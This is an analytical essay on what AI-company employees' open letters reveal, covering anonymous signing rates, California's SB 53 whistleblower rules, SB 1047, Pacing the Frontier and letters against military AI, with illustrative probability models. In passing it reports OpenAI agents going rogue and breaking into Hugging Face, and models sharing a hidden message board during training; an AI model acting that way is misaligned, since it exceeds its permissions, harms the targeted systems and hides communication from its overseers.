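For a *verified anonymous signature*, the organisers check that a person works where they claim to, perhaps through a work email address, and then publish the employer without the name. Signers have to trust the organisers to keep the names secret, even if the organisers are hacked or sued. Checking by work email is also risky, because the message may pass through the employer's mail system.

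Some employees will sign a letter only if they can do so anonymously. Without anonymous signatures, *A Right to Warn* would probably have had no current OpenAI employees among its signatories, and critics could have dismissed it as the complaint of people who had left.

Readers learn much less from an anonymous signature than from a named one. In akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, the anonymous entries give an employer but no job title, so readers can't tell how many of Anthropic's 128 anonymous signers are senior researchers and how many work in other areas, such as sales. They also can't tell whether anyone signed twice, once by name and once anonymously.

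Anonymity also makes it impossible to follow people from one letter to the next. Nanda, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed *A Right to Warn* and, two years later, *Pacing the Frontier*, when Saunders and Ziegler were working at Anthropic. The four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously in 2024 might also have signed in 2026, or they might have stopped worrying.

### Anonymous shares and what they measure

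Six of the 13 signers of *A Right to Warn* (46%) were anonymous. So were about half the signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* in an early count, and 267 of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day (24%). The share of anonymous signers seems to reflect fear of the employer. It was higher for the first two letters, which put pressure on the signers' own employers, than for the third, which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed.

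The shares at individual companies don't fit that reading so well.

| Employer | Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |

Anthropic's signers were anonymous more often than Meta's, although Meta's figure rests on only 11 people. If the share of anonymous signers measured fear of the employer, Anthropic's should be among the lowest, because its chief executive signed, and Meta's among the highest, because Mark Zuckerberg was complaining about his rivals' "doom" that same day.

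One reason is that fear can stop people from signing at all, and those people are missing from both the number of anonymous signers and the total number of signers. Here are three invented companies, each with 100 employees who would sign if it were safe.

| Fear of the employer | Sign by name | Sign anonymously | Don't sign | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Moderate | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
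| High | 5 | 2 | 93 | 29% |

Moderate fear leads people to sign anonymously. At the third company, most people are too frightened to trust even the organisers and don't sign. The few who do are mainly people who don't mind being named, so the anonymous share is lower than at the second company, although fear is greater. Meta's 18% anonymous share could come from a company where staff feel safe or from one where only the bold signed.

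People also withhold their names for reasons unrelated to punishment. They may dislike publicity, expect abuse online or not want to influence the people they manage. Others worry about seeming to speak for the company. Stephanie Chan of Google noted in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that she had signed in a personal capacity, and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta added that the opinion was strictly his own. Someone with the same worry could have signed anonymously instead.

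Google's 35% may therefore reflect fear, caution about publicity or the way the link spread there. But Swante Scholz, a Google employee who signed by name, wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

### What the law protects

*A Right to Warn* complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, when many of the risks its signers feared were not yet regulated. California partly closed this gap in September 2025 with SB 53. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), developers may no longer use any policy or contract to stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company.

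According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees can safely report a violation of the law. But if a catastrophic risk doesn't involve a violation, only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents are clearly protected if they report it. That group might be a small safety team or a large part of the company, and a court may have to decide which.

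The risk must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. State fines for retaliation are capped at $10,000 per violation, but an employee can also sue for damages.

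Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform the board every quarter. This meets part of the second request in *A Right to Warn*. The requirement applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the institute counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions.

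SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover statements to newspapers or the public, so it doesn't protect an employee who signs an open letter, though other labour laws may. If the new channels work, some worried staff may use them instead of signing letters. Outsiders would then see fewer signatures even if concern was rising, and companies don't have to publish how many reports they receive.

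No general federal law protects private-sector AI staff who warn of dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, while private-sector protections generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken the law.

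Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still debating what to include in that bill as of 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

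## Signing against the employer and signing with it

Employees deciding whether to sign a letter sometimes already know their company's position on the question. In September 2024, some staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported a California bill that their employers opposed. In July 2026, staff at the same companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and this time OpenAI endorsed the text, as did Anthropic. The second list of signatories is about 12 times as long as the first, but a typical name on it is probably weaker evidence of worry.

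### The SB 1047 letter

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for developers of models that cost $100 million or more to train, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. Two former OpenAI employees described its main provisions in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). Developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, and could face consequences if misleading the public led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also protect staff who told the state attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

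OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, saying it would slow innovation. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta launched with IBM, also opposed it. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the group called the bill's requirements technically infeasible. The San Francisco Standard counted Google DeepMind among the opponents. Tech.co lists Anthropic as a supporter, but in August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some aspects still seemed "concerning or ambiguous". Saunders and Kokotajlo reported that Anthropic had concluded the bill was likely beneficial on net. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported the bill.

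Tech.co counted 113 current and former employees on the staff letter and quoted the Standard's finding that 37 of the signers worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The 37 excludes anonymous signers, so it is a minimum. The other signers included former staff and people whose employers did not oppose the bill, such as Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and, as Axios noted, xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele. Tech.co's headline about workers rebelling therefore definitely applies to about a third of the signers.

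The 15 signatures from OpenAI staff are striking because only three months earlier, none of the company's current employees had signed *A Right to Warn* by name. Between the two letters, OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to former employees' equity, or staff had at least had more time to believe that it had. The SB 1047 letter was also less confrontational, since its signers disagreed with OpenAI about a law, whereas *A Right to Warn* accused AI companies of withholding information from the public. Opposing an employer's lobbying is probably less risky than accusing it of misconduct, so these 15 signatures are weaker evidence of intense worry than the four anonymous ones from June.

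The signers also had a personal reason to support the bill, since its whistleblower protections would have covered them. Someone who doubted that AI would soon help anyone build a biological weapon might still have wanted those protections. But the letter said that severe risks might come soon, so such a person could not have signed it with complete sincerity.

Saunders and Kokotajlo had sent their own letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature on 22 August. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to ensure that its systems were safe, and had resigned because they lost trust that it would develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They were worried about AI before they took the job and came to distrust OpenAI through working there, a distinction that a list of names could not have shown.

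Most of their letter attacks OpenAI's reasons for opposing the bill. They argued that:

- OpenAI had already agreed to most of the requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, so the bill would mainly force it to show that it was keeping its word.
- The federal proposals that OpenAI pointed to would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company releasing a product that would foreseeably cause catastrophe.
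- Developers had no reason to flee California, because the rules would apply to anyone doing business there.

Both men later also signed the staff letter, so adding up the signers of the two letters would count them twice.

Opponents of the bill also circulated letters. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cited research concluding that large language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". A public *Open Letter* asking for a veto included a form for adding a name. An employee's signature on NetChoice's letter would have been good evidence of low concern about extinction, but neither letter was written by developers' staff, so they don't help an outsider estimate how many people at OpenAI or Meta agreed with their company.

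Newsom vetoed the bill that September and, according to the California State Senate, convened a working group on frontier models. The veto came only weeks after the staff letter was published and removed the reason for anyone else to sign.

### Who was behind *Pacing the Frontier*

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped with the 2026 statement, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* treats them as its organisers. Axios reported the day after publication that Sam Altman had told reporters OpenAI helped shape the statement's language.

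If Altman was right, the mild wording was a way to attract hesitant employees and may also have been what an employer was willing to accept. His remark is hard to check, though, and by then he had an interest in associating OpenAI with a popular letter.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their endorsements after the statement came out, so most of the 1,134 people on the first day's list must have signed before their company had publicly backed it. They weren't necessarily taking a risk. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, so its staff had little reason to expect trouble for agreeing. The risk for OpenAI staff would have depended on what they had heard internally and whether they could see that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were also signing.

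OpenAI's endorsement was conditional. The company wrote that at some point AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman did not sign, but told reporters that "we agree on a lot of the principles", according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he now backed legislation to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had "changed tack" after its agents went rogue. Two years earlier, OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047.

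Google's staff had less indication of their employer's position. The company did not immediately reply to a request for comment for *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had recently proposed an international standards body for new models, and two of his senior colleagues, Jasjeet Sekhon and Anca Dragan, signed.

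Meta declined to comment to Gold. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that day about rival labs' talk of doom. He also told The New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", The Next Web reported. Although he was defending open AI rather than replying to the statement, his remarks gave Meta's staff no encouragement to support it. Meta had joined the letter in favour of open models a few days before.

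Yet Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement and wrote on its website that AI was progressing at a rate society might not be ready for, and that it would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". The website presents all such comments as personal views. A Meta researcher who signed would have been disagreeing with Zuckerberg's tone but agreeing with Zhao, so it isn't clear whether the company's 62 signers were going against their employer or following a boss.

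### Publicity, profit and the race

The Next Web collected three objections to the statement. In one, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. This is an objection to the policy, and someone could raise it while believing that every signer was sincere. Dean Ball of OpenAI gave a partial answer in remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted. He said that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with, and that other countries would follow.

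The other two objections concern the signers' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the company heads, "It is their company. They could just stop." Rebecca Bellan, a reporter at TechCrunch, made a similar point to CBS News. She allowed that people at OpenAI might be personally worried but noted that the company had not slowed down. If she was being cynical, she said, competition mattered more.

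In the statement, the signers answer that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. Each scores 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing is better for a company whatever its rival does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both race and score 1, although both would prefer 3. Staff at either company could sincerely want somebody to make both companies slow down while their own employer keeps racing.

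Vie McCoy of OpenAI liked the letter because it asked the government for something the labs could not do alone. Experts told Nolan that companies want a neutral, government-backed way to verify that everyone is slowing down by the same rules. If the experts are right, the fact that OpenAI had not stopped is poor evidence that its employees were insincere.

But the dilemma shows only that a worried person could honestly sign and keep racing, not that the people who signed were worried. The scores in the example don't have to be about safety. Two companies tired of spending enormous sums to keep up with each other might rank the four outcomes in the same order, and they too would want an outside party to enforce a slowdown. Antitrust law exists largely because competitors want to agree to compete less, and Geoff Penington, who signed at OpenAI, mentioned that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust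 issues.

John Schulman of Thinking Machines, commenting on the statement, conceded part of Sinofsky's point. He wanted the labs to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Unlike stopping, this would do a company little harm if its rivals refused to join in.

The third objection is that large developers support rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The Next Web called this a charge and "not a proven motive". Fortune (2024) recalled that many people were already suspicious when Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023. The history of SB 1047 is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that large developers think every safety rule is good for business. The bill put its burden on expensive models, and three of the largest developers opposed it.

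A more careful sceptic could say that the companies want rules they have helped to write, and point to Altman's remark about the wording. The companies also had another reason to want an orderly system in 2026. According to Nolan, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks that summer and OpenAI to delay the full release of another, and it had done so with few rules or explanations. A company might prefer predictable limits to sudden ones like these even if it thought its models were harmless.

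All these motives explain a company's endorsement better than they explain an engineer's signature. But they can influence engineers too, because employees own shares and generally want their company to do well. If a letter looks good for the company, more employees who aren't worried about risk will sign it.

### How much a name is worth

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 3,000 of whom are worried about AI, and might oppose or endorse a letter on regulation. The rates below are invented to illustrate the effect of the company's stance.

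| | Company opposes the letter | Company endorses the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Worried staff who sign | 4% (120 people) | 20% (600 people) |
| Other staff who sign | 0.1% (7 people) | 5% (350 people) |
| Total signatures | 127 | 950 |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 | 4 |
| Share of signers who are worried | 94% | 63% |

The employer's endorsement makes worried staff five times as likely to sign and unworried staff 50 times as likely. This difference is plausible because worried staff already had a reason to sign, and some would have signed almost regardless of the consequences. Unworried staff had very little reason to sign until it became a way to agree with their employer. A signature on the longer list is therefore much weaker evidence that the person who signed is worried.

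The endorsed letter is still useful, because 600 worried people sign it, compared with 120 who sign the opposed one. Not signing the endorsed letter is also slightly stronger evidence that someone isn't worried. Among non-signers, 27% are worried if the company endorses the letter and 29% if it opposes it, compared with 30% of the whole workforce.

The ratio of 40 is fragile because it depends on only seven unworried signers. If another 21 unworried people signed out of resentment towards management, or because they wanted whistleblower protection, the ratio would drop to 10 and the share of signers who are worried to 81%. An observer can treat a signature against the employer as near-proof of worry only if they are confident that hardly anybody signs for such reasons.

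How much a signature should change an observer's mind also depends on what the observer believed about the company beforehand. Suppose 10% of staff are worried at a company whose chief executive dislikes talk of doom, and 50% at a company whose chief executive signs. Suppose also that worried staff are 40 times as likely to sign as unworried staff at the first company, and 4 times as likely at the second. A signer is then about equally likely to be worried at either company, but the signature raises that probability from 10% to 82% at the first and only from 50% to 80% at the second. By the same reasoning, a name from Meta on *Pacing the Frontier* should probably change an observer's mind more than a name from Anthropic, even if the two signers are equally worried.

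### From 113 names to 1,324

The number of signatories rose from 113 in September 2024 to 1,324 in early August 2026. This increase is not a reliable measure of growing alarm among AI developers' staff, because too many other things changed between the two letters.

The next table compares the Standard's count with the named signers in akrolsmir's copy of the 2026 list. It leaves out anonymous signers because the Standard's figures appear to do so.

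| Company | Stance on SB 1047 | Staff who signed in 2024 | Stance on *Pacing the Frontier* | Named staff who signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | 15 | Endorsed | 272 |
| Google | Opposed | 19 (DeepMind only) | No public position | 124 (all of Google) |
| Meta | Opposed | 3 | Declined to comment | 51 |

The number of signers from OpenAI grew 18-fold, from 15 in September 2024 to 272, but its workforce had also grown about 14-fold since late 2023, from some 770 employees to the 10,473 on LinkedIn in July 2026. The 272 were 2.6% of staff. The 15 were 1.9% if OpenAI still had only 770 employees in September 2024, but it had surely grown by then, and if it had 2,000, they were 0.75%. If the workforce was between 770 and 2,000, the share who signed rose by a factor of 1.3 to 3.5, which is a modest increase given that the later letter was easier to sign in nearly every way.

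OpenAI is the only company in the table that opposed one letter and then endorsed the other. If its endorsement had been the main reason more of its staff signed, its number of signatories should have grown much faster than Meta's, but Meta's grew 17-fold without an endorsement. This is weak evidence that a company's official position matters less than the invented rates suggest. Meta had only three signatories in 2024, and two more that year would have cut its growth to about tenfold. Zhao's signature may also have had the same effect on Meta's staff as the company's endorsement had on OpenAI's.

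The two texts also asked for different things. The 2024 signers backed a bill on the governor's desk that would have imposed duties on their employers, while the 2026 signers asked the government to help develop tools that might never be used against anyone. Many people who would have refused to sign the first text could sign the second without having become more worried. However, the 113 signers in 2024 include former employees, and the 2026 statement was for current staff, so the number of current staff who signed must have risen by more than the totals suggest.

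Events must have made some employees more worried. Axios listed several from the months before the statement: Anthropic's disclosure in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades, its warning in June that AI might soon build its own successors, and the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. But they also made companies friendlier to regulation and gave organisers a good moment to ask for signatures, so the list of signatories would have grown even if no employee had become more worried.

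A few signers described changing their minds. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of AI progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Penington said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. These remarks are better evidence of rising worry than the difference between two signature totals, although they come from very few people.

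Comparing individuals would help more. Olah and Jan Leike signed both letters, so they don't contribute to the rise. The most informative cases are people who already worked at a developer in 2024, knew about the SB 1047 letter, and signed only in 2026. Even they might have changed their minds about regulation, or about how their manager would react, rather than about the danger.

The employers moved further toward supporting pacing after July. Alarm grew in August, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, when it emerged that OpenAI's models had for months shared what amounted to a message board during training. By September, according to Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'*, Altman was arguing that development should go more slowly than it otherwise might if safety required it, though "pacing" did not mean "stopping". President Trump rejected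 calls for a slowdown. If staff now signed another general statement in favour of pacing, they would be agreeing with their chief executives and disagreeing with the White House, and even a very long list of signatures could reveal little about any one signer.

That month, in the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Wiener and two lawmakers from New York and Illinois made a more demanding proposal. They asked the leading companies to agree among themselves to pace development, with independent verification, until safety research catches up. A staff letter asking their own company to join such a pact before its rivals did would be harder to sign than *Pacing the Frontier*, so fifty names on it might be better evidence of worry than another thousand on a text the company has already endorsed.

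## Letters about military use, and what changes with the subject

An engineer may refuse to help build weapons but think it far-fetched that AI will escape human control, while a colleague who fears losing control of AI may see nothing wrong with selling software to an army. Google's staff have signed letters about military work in far larger numbers than letters about the pace of AI, so an outsider who treated every signature as the same kind of worry would badly misread the company.

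### Project Maven

Project Maven was a US military programme whose software picked out vehicles and other objects in drone video and flagged them for human analysts. Google supplied AI technology, engineers and expertise, according to a Guardian commentary excerpted by Stanford CIS. Fortune (2018) reported that the company called the contract a test on unclassified images and said the technology was "for non-offensive uses only".

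The signers wanted Google to cancel the project and adopt a public policy of never building warfare technology. Google had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. They replied, in the text IT-Online printed, that the military could easily use the software to help with those tasks once Google delivered it.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees that spring, so the 3,100 people who had signed by early April made up 3.6% of staff, and the 4,600 who had signed by June made up 5.4%. Dozens of the early signers were senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). According to a New York Times passage reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, a Google spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain the project.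 That can't account for the roughly 1,500 people who signed later. In May about a dozen employees resigned, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*.

Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who had signed an academics' letter supporting the protest, noted in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018) that Google now ruled out AI weapons but not other work for the military. Later that year, Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, Google said it withdrew because it lacked the necessary clearances and couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. Google employees therefore had good reason to believe that petitions worked.

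The Maven letter says almost nothing about the dangers of AI itself. Its one phrase on the subject is "growing fears of biased and weaponised AI", which the signers give as a reason Google was struggling to keep the public's trust. They feared that the Pentagon would use the software to help kill people, not that nobody would be able to control it. Someone who expected AI to remain limited to tasks like recognising vehicles could have signed. The letter's 4,600 signatures are strong evidence of objections to military work, but almost no evidence of how many people at Google feared a loss of control.

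### The DeepMind letter of 2024

In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed an internal letter against military contracts. TIME obtained a copy. The signers stressed that they were not writing about "the geopolitics of any particular conflict", but they linked to a report that Google sold cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli military. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers used Google Cloud, to end military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to prevent future military use.

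Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's terms of service legally bound its customers. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the requests, according to four people who spoke to TIME.

This letter, too, concerns who uses the technology. The signers appealed to Google's principles and to DeepMind's reputation for ethical AI. They could also point to a promise. When Google bought the lab in 2014, DeepMind's leaders insisted that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. That gave people who objected to military work a reason to prefer DeepMind as an employer, so the 5% may partly reflect who applied to work there.

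About ten times as many DeepMind staff signed the military letter as signed that year's two letters about severe risks from AI. One current employee signed *A Right to Warn* in June, and 19 signed the SB 1047 letter by name in September. The gap could come from how difficult each letter was to sign, even if the same number of people held each concern. The military letter circulated inside the company, so signing it didn't mean criticising Google in public. It also expressed the belief that DeepMind's leadership shared its concerns, which made it easier for a loyal employee to sign. The SB 1047 signers publicly contradicted their employer about a law.

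### *We Will Not Be Divided*

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to allow its use for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon considered invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

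Staff at those two companies responded with *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. According to Axios, they also wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". So this letter, unlike most, was partly meant to show colleagues and rivals what staff thought.

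The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. Lee (2026) reported that current and former employees of both companies could sign, but Engadget described all the signers as verified current employees. Either way, most signers were current staff, since *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) counted 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February.

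| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Google signers per OpenAI signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, evening | Over 160 | Over 40 | About 4 |
| 27 February | 176 | 47 | 3.7 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 6.2 |
| Early March | About 800 | 98 | About 8 |

The last row is an estimate. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, gave a total of nearly 900 names on 10 March. A Hacker News user, posting in *What will OpenAI employees do now who have signed notdividedorg petition*, counted 98 from OpenAI. Subtracting those 98 leaves about 800 for Google.

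A signer had to reject two uses of AI but didn't need a view on whether AI might escape control. Someone who fears losing control of AI has an extra reason to keep it away from weapons, but someone who just dislikes government surveillance could sign too.

The same dispute produced other texts with different subjects. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In the passage that Nolan quoted, they warned that punishing the company would damage American competitiveness. *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress*, from founders, engineers and investors, objected to the government retaliating against a company that had declined to change a contract, an objection that a defence contractor could share. A third group connected the Pentagon's demands to deportations. It called on Google, Microsoft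 and Amazon to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. "Concern about military AI" therefore covers several concerns, some of them more about the government in office than about AI.

Google's AI staff also sent Dean a private petition. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported more than 100 signatures, but its organiser, Alex Turner, put the number at about 250. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people reacted with a heart, and he approached them privately about the petition. This was an efficient way to collect signatures, but because he sought out people who already agreed with him, the count doesn't show how widely staff shared their view.

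### The letter of April 2026

On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. Many worked at DeepMind, according to *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a Washington Post report in News India Times. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 20 signatories were directors, senior directors or vice presidents.

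This letter comes closer to stating a view on AI than the Maven letter did. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the signers as writing that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". Their main argument was still about oversight. They said that on classified networks Google would not know how the Pentagon was using its models and could not stop it. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) reports that they also warned of "irreparable damage to Google's reputation", much as the Maven signers had.

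Google signed the deal anyway. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that the letter had around a thousand signatures by early May. That is about 0.5% of Google's roughly 187,000 employees, a tenth of the share who signed the Maven letter.

Some employees may have come to accept military work, but other changes would have reduced the number of signatures even if nobody had. The lower count therefore doesn't show that only a tenth as many people objected. The same researcher said that some staff had never heard of the letter, and that many didn't know about the deal because Google had not told them. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which probably also reduced the letter's reach. She added that layoffs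 had weakened employees' position, which makes signing riskier. Staff also had less reason to expect success, because Google had removed its pledge against AI weapons in 2025, and OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms.

### Why Google leads one list and OpenAI the other

On 28 February, signatories of *We Will Not Be Divided* from Google outnumbered those from OpenAI by about six to one. Five months later, on the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI had 330 signatories and Google had 191. One possible explanation is that Google's staff worry about weapons and OpenAI's about losing control of AI, but there are at least three others.

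Google had more signers on the military letter than OpenAI because it is a much larger company. Google's 573 signers were 0.3% of its workforce, while OpenAI's 93 were at least 0.9% of a workforce of fewer than 10,000. OpenAI's staff were therefore about three times as likely to sign, even though they seem to be a small minority of the signers. Comparing OpenAI with DeepMind matters more, because their staff do similar work. If DeepMind had about 10,000 people, its rate was higher than OpenAI's as long as more than about 100 of Google's signers worked there, but the counts don't show how many did.

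Workforce size can't explain the reversal, however, because neither company's grew or shrank enough in five months. OpenAI's count was 3.5 times as high on the second letter as on the first, while Google's was a third as high, so the ratio between the companies shifted by a factor of about 11.

A difference in reach could explain much of this. Any Google employee might have heard about a Pentagon deal, but a statement for people at frontier AI companies may have circulated mostly around DeepMind. It did spread beyond the lab, but outsiders don't know how far.

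Google also has a stronger tradition of protest. In its early days the company encouraged employees to speak out, and they have circulated petitions on many subjects. Fortune (2018) reported that, a few months after the Maven letter, as many as 1,400 employees signed another about Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China. If this tradition made Google's staff readier to sign any letter, more of them should have signed *Pacing the Frontier* too. It could explain the reversal only if it applies mainly to ethical objections to particular customers, with organisers and contacts remaining from earlier campaigns.

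The timing of the contracts also differed. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on Friday 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, while Google did not sign until April. From that weekend, only Google employees could still hope to prevent their company's deal. This could explain why Google gained more than 200 names between 28 February and early March, while OpenAI gained about five. But some OpenAI employees may have stopped signing because they were satisfied, since Sam Altman had told staff on the Friday that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. And Google already had about four times as many names as OpenAI on the Thursday evening, before OpenAI had a deal.

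The amount of criticism a contract draws seems to depend more on its timing than on how bad it is for the signers' cause. Legal experts told Nolan that Google's terms appeared more permissive than OpenAI's, partly because Google must adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Yet Google's deal attracted less criticism, even inside the company.

OpenAI endorsed the July statement, and its agents had just broken into Hugging Face. Both facts help explain its larger numbers. Google took no public position. Its staff may still be less worried about losing control than OpenAI's, but the reversal would probably have happened even if both groups were equally worried.

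### Placing people on two dimensions

Individual names can separate the two concerns better than totals can, if the same people had a chance to sign several letters. The earlier formula for signing needs only a second kind of concern:

P(sign) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uM + vL − c))).

M is a person's concern about military use and L is their concern about losing control of AI, each scored from 0 to 10. The weights u and v measure how much M and L influence signing, and c measures how hard the letter is to sign. This example uses two invented employees and three invented letters, and c is 6 for every letter. Anna has an M of 8 and an L of 2, and Ben has an M of 2 and an L of 8.

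| Letter | u | v | Anna signs | Ben signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against weapons contracts | 1 | 0 | 88% | 2% |
| For tools to slow AI research | 0 | 1 | 2% | 88% |
| Against AI control of nuclear weapons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% | 27% |

Anna and Ben are equally likely to sign the third letter, so it doesn't distinguish them. The first two letters do, but only if an observer notes which one each person signed. Someone who only counted signatures would probably find one each and think Anna and Ben were alike.

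Political scientists use similar models on legislators, who can add their names to bills that colleagues have introduced. The models place members who often co-sponsor the same bills close together on a map, and researchers work out what each axis represents by looking at which bills separate its two ends. Jeffery Talbert and Matthew Potoski found in 2002 that co-sponsorship in the US House of Representatives revealed more dimensions than floor votes did, because party leaders have less influence over co-sponsorship. As with co-sponsorship, a name missing from an employee letter can mean opposition, indifference or ignorance of the text. But legislators can choose from thousands of bills, all open to every member, while staff at AI developers have had perhaps a dozen letters, many of them open to only one or two companies.

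Chris Olah and Jan Leike, for example, both signed the SB 1047 letter and *Pacing the Frontier*, which puts them fairly high on L, but neither text says much about M. Neither signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, but they could not have, because they worked at Anthropic. Treating their missing signatures as refusals would make them look indifferent to military AI when their own company was in court over it.

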